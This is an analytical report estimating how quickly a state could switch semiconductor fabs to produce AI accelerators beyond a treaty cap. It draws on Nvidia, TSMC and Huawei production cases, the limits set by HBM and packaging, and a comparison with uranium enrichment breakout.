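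A proven design doesn't guarantee production. In 2025 the US government said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with American export rules. But Nvidia didn't plan to resume making it, according to a report relayed by Zafar in *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*, because TSMC had given the production lines to other chips. SK hynix had also warned that it might struggle to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A government in a breakout could order its own fab to free up production lines, but not a foreign company to supply HBM.

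Storing masks would probably be lawful under the MIRI draft. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment might include masks, but the rules for such equipment restrict only sales and transfers. A state that makes some accelerators under a cap needs a mask set anyway.

### Wafers that need only their upper layers

Makers of gate arrays build a chip's lower layers in advance, as a regular grid of unconnected transistors. They store the wafers and add the wiring when a customer sends a design. Structured ASICs, a variant from the early 2000s, combine this approach with ready-made blocks. The customer needs fewer masks and waits only for the last part of the fab's work, but gets a larger and slower chip than a fully custom one.

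Taalas, which builds AI models into its chips' circuitry, has borrowed the idea. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) describes Taalas's first chip, the HC1, as an 815-square-millimetre die made on TSMC's six-nanometre process. The chip stores a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and needs no HBM. To change the model, Taalas changes two metal layers out of more than 100.

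Taalas's turnaround time is two months, but reports differ on what that covers. Cherney, writing for Reuters in February 2026, reported that TSMC takes about two months to finish fabricating a customised chip, compared with roughly six months for a Blackwell. The Next Platform says the two months run from receiving a model's parameters to having working cards. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) gives two months as the tapeout time. All these figures appear to come from the company.

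The stage times provide a check on the fastest version, from parameters to cards. Ordinary assembly and test take at least four weeks and an advanced mask takes about 11 days, which leaves about three weeks for the fab. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, that is enough for 14 to 21 layers, whereas a blank wafer would need more than 100 days. Unless Taalas paid for exceptional priority, it could therefore meet this schedule only by starting from wafers with most of their layers finished. This fits Cherney's description of a nearly complete chip that Taalas then customises.

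Taalas's product is an AI chip whichever model it carries, so it isn't evidence that a fab can turn a permitted chip into a capped one this way. The chip also can't train a new model. But a state that already had a model could use such chips to run it on a large scale without waiting for HBM. Taalas expects its second chip to hold about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion would need about 50 of them. AMD has agreed to buy Taalas and plans to use its technology alongside AMD's own accelerators (AMD, 2026).

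A phone processor and an accelerator won't share their lower layers unless they are designed to. Those layers fix the size of the die and the position of its transistors, and the largest accelerators cover several times the area of a phone processor. A state would have to design a permitted chip around the accelerator's lower layers and accept that the chip would be unusually large and expensive.

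If the two designs shared their early layers, the fab would always contain wafers that could become either chip. Suppose they share the first 65 of 75 layers, and the fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and takes 90 days to finish each one. About 65,000 of the 75,000 wafers in the line would not yet have reached the layers that differ. If the masks for the accelerator's last 10 layers were ready, the first of these wafers would leave the fab as accelerators after about 12 days.

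A state could also start ordinary accelerator wafers and stop them partway. Wafers with 10 layers left would need about 12 more days in the fab, and those with 35 left would need about six weeks. But a state would have little reason to leave a wafer nearly finished, since tested dies save more time. Stopping early makes sense mainly if the agreement counts only completed wafers, or if the wafers could still become a permitted product. The MIRI draft limits only "AI chips", so a state could argue that an unfinished wafer contains none.

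### A bank of dies and memory

A state that has stored tested dies and HBM only has to package them and test the finished accelerators. Such a stock can be large. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend accelerators, obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of American export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* relays a separate estimate of more than two million.

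Physical evidence supports these accounts. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several Ascend 910C accelerators and found TSMC-made dies and an older generation of HBM.

Chinese companies stocked up on memory before the United States restricted it. News of the plan leaked in August 2024, and the controls took full effect at the end of December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, including seven million that Samsung sent in the last month. That was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, more than the roughly 1.45 million that the TSMC dies could have supplied at two dies each.

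A die bank lets a state produce a burst of chips, but output then falls to what its scarcest input allows. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. They expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

Packaging capacity limits how fast a state can use its banked dies. A million dies would make 500,000 accelerators with two dies each. At 27 packages per interposer wafer, packaging them would require about 18,500 interposer wafers, which would take almost four months at a plant that handles 5,000 a month. The dies take up little room. If a wafer yields 36 good dies, a million would come from about 28,000 wafers, which would fit in around 1,100 of the boxes fabs use for wafers.

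A cap that counts only finished accelerators would allow all of this. The MIRI draft would at least restrict one source of memory, because it bars anyone from salvaging parts from discarded AI chips without authorisation. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction.

### Full-strength dies sold as weaker chips

Chipmakers routinely sell one die design as several products. A large die often has a defect somewhere, so designers divide it into many identical units, and the maker switches off the faulty ones after testing. Nvidia's full Hopper die has 144 of these units, but the fastest H100 uses 132. A maker can also switch off working units to create a slower product.

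Nvidia used Hopper for a series of chips that complied with American export rules. The H800 kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI but had slower links to other chips. After the rules changed, Nvidia offered the H20, which has much less arithmetic speed than the H100 but more memory.

TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, at 13 times the H20's computing performance. That comparison seems to mix two kinds of rating. The H200's figure of 3,958 trillion operations a second assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros, while the H20's figure of 296 trillion does not. Without that assumption, the H200 is about 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

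A maker can limit a chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses on the die to disable units, or by leaving out part of the package. Patel and colleagues describe the B30A, a proposed version of Nvidia's B300 for China with half the performance. A package built with one processor die instead of two can't gain the second later, so the buyer can compensate only by using twice as many chips. Patel and colleagues consider this practical for AI work.

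Other limits depend on firmware or drivers, the software that controls the chip. These are less secure because whoever controls that software can change the limit on chips already in use. In 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from one of its gaming cards. Readers normally can't tell from a specification sheet which kind of limit a chip has.

The difference matters less to a state that controls the factory. Even a permanent limit affects only the chips to which the maker has already applied it. Dies still in the fab are at full strength, and the maker can leave them that way. In the example fab, the 75,000 wafers in the line would contain about 2.7 million good dies, none of which would need a new mask. The first dies to leave the fab would become finished accelerators two to three months later, after testing and packaging. If the maker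 applied the limit only at final test, chips already in packaging could be ready within days.

Making weakened accelerators also gives a state a lawful reason to keep its HBM suppliers and packaging plants busy. Switching from them would therefore avoid the shortage of HBM and packaging that a switch from phone processors would face.

Whether this is lawful depends on how the agreement defines and counts capped chips. The MIRI draft defines AI chips mainly by their purpose, so an H20 would be capped regardless of its speed. But if the Executive Council set the quota in H100-equivalents, the draft's unit of computing capacity, each H20 would count as 0.15 of an H100. A quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then allow about 670,000 H20s, each made from a Hopper die.

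### Permitted chips that need no switch

Modern gaming graphics processors have units for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in AI. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards to train a language model with about two billion parameters from scratch. They ran 24 cards for ten days and then 96 for seven more, at an estimated rental cost of $6,900. The model performed almost as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

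Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and the model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the run took about 1.7 × 10²² operations. The MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring above 10²². At the same speed per card, 1,000 cards would reach the draft's prohibited level of 10²⁴ in 56 days. Matching one H100, as the draft rates it, would take nearly five cards.

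Larger models would probably run less efficiently. The RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory and lacks NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's accelerators, so a model spread across many cards would spend more time moving data. Patel and colleagues consider chips with graphics memory unsuitable for training leading language models with current methods or for running them at scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues, however, that the performance lost by linking many gaming processors might not deter a determined actor.

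Buyers already use these gaming cards for AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Blackwell gaming GPUs go through blower-style transformation* describes Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards on factory-like lines and sell them at a premium to AI customers. A rebuilt RTX 5090 cost about $4,156. Luo and colleagues chose the RTX 5090 because it gave them more computing for their money than data-centre processors.

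If a cap excludes gaming chips, a state can therefore build up computing power without breaking the cap. If the example fab made gaming processors with dies as large as an accelerator's and got 36 good dies per wafer, it could supply 900,000 cards a month, none of which would need HBM or CoWoS. If the cards performed as well as those in Luo and colleagues' experiment, a month's output would equal roughly 190,000 H100s and a year's would equal more than two million, though probably fewer for large models.

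A wider cap would catch more of these chips but restrict more ordinary products. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that in 2022, AI chips for data centres were less than 1 percent of all chips made on seven-nanometre or newer processes. A definition based on HBM would spare almost all the other chips, including gaming processors. A definition based on speed could include the fastest gaming processors, but would encourage makers to design chips just below the speed limit, as Nvidia did with its export versions.

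*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which tests ways to recognise AI training from a chip's activity, notes that AI governance proposals generally don't cover consumer hardware. The MIRI draft partly covers it. Its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and may extend to other hardware that people can repurpose for AI, but it leaves the details to an annex. Its separate rule on clusters applies to any networked group with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. A cluster of 41 RTX 5090s would exceed that, so a state would have to declare a cluster like the one Luo and colleagues used.

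The cluster rule doesn't stop people from owning gaming cards separately. If the production cap didn't cover gaming processors, a state could let millions of the cards accumulate in homes, shops and small offices, then collect them in an open breakout. The speed of its fabs wouldn't matter, but the state would still need time to gather the cards, install them in servers and connect them.

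## How long have real production switches taken?

There is no public record of how long a complete switch from phone processors to accelerators has taken. The closest evidence is a July 2025 estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that restarting production of the H20 accelerator would take about nine months. The stage times for an N5 accelerator with masks ready add up to five to eight months, depending on whether HBM is in stock. A wait for space in a full fab could explain much of the difference.

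Nvidia's H200, TSMC's move from phone chips to AI chips in 2026, and Huawei's choice between phones and accelerators each resemble part of a switch to capped accelerators. None of these companies was acting in secret or under inspection, so the cases help estimate manufacturing time but not how soon inspectors would notice a switch.

### Restarting the H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a special licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped sales. According to Reuters' *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*, Nvidia then voided its customers' orders and cancelled the capacity it had booked at TSMC, and TSMC gave the lines to other customers. The government relented in July. The dates below come mainly from Caixin Global's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025) and from news reports at the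 time.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | The US government requires a licence, and H20 sales to China stop |
| 27 April | Nvidia ends a quarter in which it takes a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock |
| 14 July | Nvidia says it has applied for a licence and expects approval |
| 16 July | Huang estimates nine months for a restart |
| Week of 21 July | Nvidia reportedly orders 300,000 more H20s from TSMC |
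| Week of 18 August | Nvidia reportedly tells suppliers to stop work on the H20 |

Huang's nine months ran from placing wafer orders to delivering finished computing products, according to a South China Morning Post article that Engineering Review reprinted. The period therefore starts before the first wafer enters the fab and may end after the accelerator is finished. The H20 uses TSMC's four-nanometre process, a version of N5, and CoWoS packaging, so the stage times for N5 should apply. They add up to seven to eight months if memory makers start the HBM on the same day as the processor wafers, and five to six if the HBM is in stock. That leaves one to four months for finding a place in the fab's schedule and for any work on the finished accelerators before delivery.

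TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) relays a Taiwanese report that TSMC's four-nanometre lines were full and that even "super hot rush" orders struggled to get priority. Memory may have been less of a problem. On 24 July SK hynix, which had supplied HBM for the H20 before the restrictions, told investors it was confident it could respond quickly.

A government in a breakout could switch in less than nine months, because it could order the fab to start accelerator wafers in place of another customer's and move them to the front of every queue. But Nvidia started with a finished design that had already sold in large numbers (TrendForce estimates about a million H20s in 2024), and a state without one would need much longer.

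Nvidia never tested the estimate. It reportedly planned at first to sell only the H20s it already had, then ordered 300,000 from TSMC because Chinese demand was strong, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to China demand*. At Huang's pace, the first deliveries from that order would have come in about April 2026. But the Chinese government urged companies to avoid the H20, and within about four weeks of the order Nvidia told Samsung and the packaging company Amkor to stop work on the chip, according to a report relayed by Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Asks Suppliers to Halt H20 Work, Information Says* (2025).

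Wafers started on the day of the order would then have been about a third of the way through the fab. If Amkor was already packaging H20s, as Reuters' account of the same report suggests, it must have been using older dies. TSMC may not have started the new wafers by then. TrendForce's own survey at the end of July found no increase in demand among Nvidia's suppliers.

Deliveries would have been a poor sign of the restart anyway, because Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock. That stock would have lasted seven or eight months at the 2024 rate of sales, almost long enough to cover the wait for new ones.

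The switch in the other direction was quicker. Nvidia lost its sales in April, and by mid-July TSMC had given the lines to other products. The reassignment took three months or less, possibly far less, since the fab only had to start different wafers. The reports do not include a completion date for the replacement chips.

### Restarting the H200 in 2026

Nvidia had largely wound down production of its Hopper accelerators, which include the H20 and the more powerful H200, when the United States began to reopen the Chinese market to the H200. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) covers the steps up to March, and Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) is the main source for the later ones.

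| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell H200s to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The US government publishes its licensing rules, and China permits three companies to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total |
| Late February | Nvidia confirms a US licence for a small number |
| Early March | The Financial Times reports that Nvidia has stopped making H200s |
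| Mid-March | Huang says Nvidia has licences and orders and is restarting production |
| Mid-July | A US official says deliveries have begun in very small numbers |
| August | China reportedly clears deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it will no longer ship Hopper accelerators to China |

The first known deliveries came in July, about four months after Huang's announcement, and were almost certainly from existing stock. Nvidia had already produced around 250,000 chips, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026), which relays the Financial Times report. Wafers started in mid-March would normally have become accelerators between mid-August and mid-September if HBM was in stock, and between mid-October and mid-November if it was not.

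Later sales could also have come from stock. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that H200s for China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July, or less than $890 million. In the next quarter, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from Hopper products licensed for China. At any price above about $13,000 each, 250,000 chips would account for both quarters' revenue. The H200 probably sold for more than that, since the much weaker H20 had sold for $10,000 to $12,000, so Nvidia could probably have filled every order without finishing any new H200s.

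Governments caused most of the delay. The first deliveries came more than seven months after Trump's announcement, and for at least the last four of those months Nvidia had finished chips waiting. Nvidia needed American licences, its customers needed Chinese permission, and an outside laboratory had to check each shipment. Even in August, the two companies that China cleared had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A state making accelerators for its own use in a breakout would face none of these requirements.

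The reports from March also said that if policy changed, Nvidia could reallocate or expand capacity for the H200 within about three months and sell from stock in the meantime. Huang's estimate for the H20, a chip from the same family, was nine months. The two estimates may be consistent, because the three months may cover only the time to regain a place at TSMC and the other suppliers. Three months is too short to take a blank wafer through the fab, testing and packaging at a normal pace. Adding the five to six months that production takes with HBM in stock gives eight to nine months. This is a guess, since neither estimate came with a breakdown.

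It is also unclear which capacity Nvidia reallocated when it stopped making H200s. The Financial Times reported that the capacity went to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of hardware. Rubin accelerators use TSMC's N3 process and H200s use a version of N5, so TSMC could not have made one in place of the other on an unchanged line. Nvidia may have moved packaging capacity, or TSMC may have converted some machines. In November, eight months after the reported change, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin systems had shipped. But Rubin was already on its way to production in March, so those eight months don't measure how long a switch takes.

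### From phone chips to AI chips at TSMC

TSMC's accounts seem to show a large switch from phone chips to AI chips. The company groups its revenue by use, and its category for high-performance computing (HPC) includes accelerators. In the third quarter of 2025, HPC brought in 57 percent of revenue and phones 30 percent, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* (2025). A year later the shares were 68 and 21 percent, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026). The figures for the quarters in between come from TSMC (2026) and its earnings calls. Multiplying each share by total revenue gives the last two columns:

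| Quarter | Total revenue | HPC share | Phone share | HPC revenue | Phone revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1bn | 57% | 30% | $18.9bn | $9.9bn |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | 55% | 32% | $18.6bn | $10.8bn |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | 61% | 26% | $21.9bn | $9.3bn |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 66% | 22% | $26.5bn | $8.8bn |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 68% | 21% | $31.8bn | $9.8bn |

Phone revenue fell by about 18 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, then recovered about half of the loss. Over the full year it hardly changed, while HPC revenue grew by almost $13 billion. Phones' share of revenue shrank mainly because the rest of the business grew.

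However, revenue is a poor measure of wafer volume. A newer process costs more per wafer, so phone makers could spend as much as before and get fewer wafers. HPC also includes processors for servers and ordinary PCs, so moving a wafer from phone chips to laptop chips raises the HPC share without producing any AI chips.

Much of the growth was on N3, where TSMC was adding capacity. TSMC (2025) reported that N3 brought in 23 percent of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and the N5 family 37 percent. A year later the figures were 33 and 28 percent. If wafers were the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue doubled while N5 revenue rose by about 7 percent. According to Beebom's *TSMC Hiking 3nm Chip Prices Due to AI Demand*, TSMC raised N3 output from around 130,000 wafers a month to 175,000. Many of the new AI chips could therefore have come from added capacity rather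 than from wafers previously meant for phones.

Some phone-chip makers did give up wafers, but they did so because demand for phones had weakened, not to make room for AI chips. On 2 April, TrendForce's *MediaTek, Qualcomm Reportedly Cut 4nm Wafer Starts* (2026) relayed reports that both companies were starting fewer wafers on TSMC's four-nanometre process and that MediaTek's total was down about 15 percent from a year earlier. AI demand had helped make memory scarce, and memory prices had risen to about four times their level a year earlier. Phone brands passed the cost on to buyers, which reduced demand for phones and their chips. ChannelNews' *Smartphone Chip Shipments Slump as Memory Prices Surge* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments of phone processors fell 15 percent in the first half of 2026, and those of MediaTek and Qualcomm fell more than 25 percent.

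The reported cuts totaled 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, enough for 15 to 20 million phone chips. The reports don't give the period, but the total is roughly one month's output from a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month. Even at $18,000 each, about the price of a more advanced N3 wafer, 30,000 wafers would be worth $540 million, or 6 percent of TSMC's phone revenue in one quarter.

AMD took some of the freed capacity for server processors, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD gains extra TSMC capacity as smartphone chip demand slows*. Saleem relays a report that TSMC was converting other four-nanometre lines to N3. AMD seems to have moved within weeks of the cuts, or a couple of months at most. This supports the claim that a fab can start a different chip on the same process without retooling if the customer already has a design in production, as AMD did. But AMD's new wafers still had to spend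 months in the fab, and they were for server processors, not accelerators.

AMD's server processors also need no HBM, and freed wafers are of limited use to an accelerator company that can't package more chips. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was easing, but in July TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. Wei also said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers among different kinds of AI processor, including the ordinary server processors that AI agents use heavily.

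A larger shift may come in 2027. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60 percent of N3 wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, counting networking chips and the processors that work alongside accelerators. If N3 output stayed at 175,000 wafers a month, the supply for phones and PCs would fall from about 70,000 wafers a month to 25,000, though TSMC is still adding capacity. Phone makers will free some of those wafers as they move their best processors to the two-nanometre process.

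The pace of these switches reflects orders and contracts more than the limits of the machines. Wei told investors in April that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers", according to TSMC's transcript. A government that controlled a fab could ignore those contracts and reassign every new wafer on the same day.

### Huawei's phones and accelerators

Huawei has faced a more direct choice between phone chips and accelerators. It designs both the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend accelerators, and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes both kinds of chip. In February 2024 Reuters reported that one facility was making both and that Huawei had given the Ascends priority, which slowed production of its Mate 60 phones. Low yields made the trade-off worse, because each working accelerator used more of the wafers that could have become phone chips.

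Huawei's shift from phone chips to accelerators at SMIC is the closest real case to a fab turning from permitted chips to capped ones. Huawei wanted both products, so it could choose between them without outbidding anyone. The case shows that a chipmaker will give up phone chips for accelerators when it values the accelerators enough. Huawei and SMIC do not publish how they divide the wafers or when they change the split, so the case does not show how long the switch took.

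Huawei's later output can't fill that gap, because the company could ship more Ascends by using its stockpile of TSMC-made dies while SMIC's lines kept making phone processors.

By 2026 memory was likely to be the tighter limit on accelerator output. The HBM that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT that year would be enough for accelerators containing only 500,000 to 600,000 Ascend dies. At 36 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 1,200 to 1,400 wafers a month to make them, or fewer than 3,000 at half that yield. If the forecast was right, moving more wafers from phones to Ascends in 2026 would not have let Huawei ship more accelerators, and the extra dies would have been stored until memory arrived.

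## How long would breakout take in total, and how does it compare with uranium?

A state with an accelerator's masks and HBM in storage could use a phone-chip fab to make 100,000 accelerators in about five to six months. Starting enough wafers would take less than a week, and fabrication, testing and packaging would take the rest of the time. With uranium enrichment, by contrast, the first weapons-grade material can appear within days, and the total time depends mostly on how much the state wants.

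No one seems to have published a breakout time for a chip fab, so these totals are calculations from the times for each stage.

### Two formulas

For chips:

breakout time = preparation + time through fab and packaging + quantity / output rate

For uranium:

breakout time = reconfiguration + settling time + SWU needed / SWU capacity

In both formulas, the first two terms are delays that hardly depend on how much the state wants, while the last term grows in proportion to that amount.

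Iran Watch assumes that a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges would do about 39 SWU a day. Fuel for one weapon takes about 1,200 SWU if the plant starts with uranium enriched to 5 percent, so the last term is about 30 days. Settling adds at most four days in Glaser's model. Reconfiguration adds no time if the operator feeds the product back through the same cascades.

Both formulas measure breakout time from the start of the work, so they overstate it if an agreement lets a state do some of that work in advance.

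### How many wafers do 100,000 accelerators need?

A standard approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge would cut off. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the result is about 65 dies. Epoch AI assumes the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which lowers the result to 62. A reasonable middle value is 63.

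Some of those dies will be defective. In its cost model for Nvidia's B200, which has two dies of about 800 mm², Epoch AI assumes that 40 to 70 percent of dies work, most likely 60 percent, and that packaging succeeds 65 to 95 percent of the time. Packaging has probably improved since, as the headline of Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, indicates. With a die yield of 60 percent and a packaging yield of 95 percent, the calculation is:

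wafers = (100,000 × 2) / (63 × 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 5,570

A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month could start the wafers it needs in 5.6 days. With the worst yields in Epoch AI's ranges, it would need 12,200 wafers, which would take 12 days to start. An accelerator with one large die, such as the H100, would need half as many wafers.

A rate of 30,000 wafers a month is large but realistic. It is about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates TSMC produced on the N5 family in late 2025. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. TweakTown relayed a report that Nvidia alone wanted about 35,000 more N3 wafers a month.

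### Is 100,000 a sensible number?

AI companies seldom publish the exact size of the clusters they train on, so the choice of 100,000 rests on rougher measures, such as electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so 100,000 would need about 100 megawatts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an Amazon data-centre campus of 960 megawatts, which at that rate could power almost a million. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore be a major facility, but far from the largest a company could build.

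It would also reach the MIRI draft's limit on training runs in about three hours, at the speed that the draft assumes.

However, 100,000 chips is only 0.5 percent of the existing stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and they say that hundreds of thousands to millions of those have no known owner. One company's unsold stock can also be larger than 100,000. Reports of Nvidia's H200 stock around the start of 2026 range from 250,000 to the 700,000 that Epoch AI takes from Reuters.

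Changing the 100,000 figure affects the breakout time less than one might expect. The table assumes that the fab makes an N5 accelerator from stored masks at its normal pace. The last column is for a state that has no HBM stockpile but receives enough HBM each month for 25,000 accelerators.

| Accelerators | Wafers | Time to start them | Total with ample HBM and packaging | Total with HBM for 25,000 a month |
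|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 557 | Half a day | 5–6 months | 5–6 months |
| 100,000 | 5,570 | 6 days | 5–6 months | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 55,700 | 8 weeks | 7–7.5 months | 3.5 years |
| 2,000,000 | 111,400 | 16 weeks | About 9 months | 7 years |

### The limits set by HBM and packaging

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of these sets the output rate:

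output rate = the lowest of what the wafers, the HBM and the packaging lines allow

The example fab would make enough wafers for about 540,000 accelerators a month. If each has 192 GB of HBM, like the B200, a year's production would need about 10.5 billion gigabits of HBM, or 30 percent of the world demand that Chiam and colleagues projected for 2026.

A state under a cap would probably have much less memory. The table's figure, enough for 25,000 accelerators a month, is close to what Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to supply for Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2026. That supply would hardly delay the first 100,000 accelerators, because memory keeps arriving while the processor wafers are in the fab. After four months the state would have enough for all 100,000, if it stops putting memory in its lawful accelerators. For a million, the fab would finish the dies within months,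 but the last of the memory would arrive years later.

Ending phone production would free some ordinary DRAM as well as processor wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 percent fall in worldwide shipments of consumer devices would release 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same capacity could make roughly 7 to 9 billion gigabits of HBM, almost enough for the example fab. But memory makers would need more stacking machines. They also have less commercial reason to switch than they once did, because profit margins on ordinary DRAM have caught up with those on HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues. A government could order the switch anyway.

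Packaging needs are harder to estimate. An interposer wafer has enough area for 27 packages the size of a B200. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and it uses a figure of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell accelerators in its cost model. If those figures cover about the same period, Nvidia got only 12 or 13 Blackwells per wafer, or somewhat more if we exclude the wafers used for its older chips. At 13 to 27 per wafer, 100,000 accelerators need about 3,900 to 8,100 interposer wafers. A plant that handles 5,000 wafers a month would take three and a half to seven weeks to process them.

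To keep up with the example fab at full output, a packaging plant would have to handle 21,000 to 44,000 interposer wafers a month. That is between a fifth and a half of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026, and little of that capacity is spare. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply in the third quarter.

Expanding packaging capacity during a breakout would be slow. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the lead time for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. A state that ordered new machines on the first day would have its first accelerators before the machines arrived.

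### SemiAnalysis's lower estimate

Chiam and colleagues modelled a switch from phone wafers to AI chips for SemiAnalysis in March 2026. In their model, about 109,000 N3 wafers, a quarter of the 437,000 that phone makers planned to use that year, would produce 700,000 extra Rubins. That is 6.4 accelerators per wafer, far fewer than the 18 in the calculation above, even though Rubin also has two large dies.

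Nvidia's support chips account for part of the gap. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a rack with 72 Rubin accelerators, 36 Vera processors and 36 switch chips. Each Vera has a main die about as large as one of Rubin's, and Chiam and colleagues count both Vera and the switches as N3 products. If the switches are equally large, each accelerator would use three large dies instead of two. That would reduce the result to 12 accelerators per wafer, still almost twice SemiAnalysis's figure.

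With three dies per accelerator, low yields could account for the rest only if about 30 percent of dies ended up in working products, compared with 57 percent in the example. The lowest die and packaging yields in Epoch AI's ranges would give 26 percent, but those ranges describe Blackwell, and a packaging yield near the bottom of its range is hard to reconcile with the 98 percent now reported. Nvidia's systems also contain smaller N3 chips for networking, which would use some of the wafers.

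Chiam and colleagues say the same wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 accelerators, or 14 per wafer, which is much closer to the calculation. That suggests the low figure for Rubin reflects something about that chip and not a general allowance for waste, although the two chips differ in design. The remaining gap has no clear explanation.

This gap makes little difference to the breakout time for 100,000 accelerators. At 6.4 accelerators per wafer, the state would need 15,600 wafers, which the fab could start in 16 days instead of six. The gap matters more afterwards, because the fab would supply about 190,000 accelerators a month instead of 540,000.

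### Totals for five starting points

The table gives the time to make 100,000 accelerators on N5 in a fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month, with enough packaging capacity to keep up. In the last column, the memory maker begins making HBM from bare wafers on the first day.

| Starting point | HBM in stock, normal pace | HBM in stock, accelerator wafers first in every queue | HBM started on day 0, normal pace |
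|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New design | 17 months or more | 15 months or more | 17 months or more |
| Finished design without masks | 5.5–6.5 months | 3.5–5 months | 7–8 months |
| Masks in storage | 5–6 months | 3–4.5 months | 7–8 months |
| Die bank | About 2 months | About 2 months | 7–8 months |
| Disabled version of the same die | 1 week to 3 months | 1 week to 3 months | HBM already arriving |

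The second column is plausible for a quantity this small. The accelerator wafers would make up only about 6 percent of the wafers in the fab, so the fab could move them ahead of all the others. Accelerator wafers started in the same week would still queue behind one another, which would reduce the gain.

A die bank saves almost no time without a matching stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because the dies have to wait for the memory. If the fab needs a new processor design, having HBM in stock saves no time, since suppliers can finish making it while the engineers are still working on the processor.

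The range for disabled chips depends on how late in production the maker applies the limit. The row also assumes that the fab already makes weakened chips at full capacity. A state that lawfully makes 50,000 of them a month would need two months to collect 100,000, even if the first chips were ready immediately.

Several things could make these times longer. A plant that could process only 5,000 interposer wafers a month would add about three to seven weeks to most of them. An N3 wafer may spend up to a month longer in the fab than an N5 wafer, and perhaps more when the lines are overloaded. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's N3 lines to run above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Waiting for space in a full fab would add more time, as it probably did in Huang's estimate for the H20.

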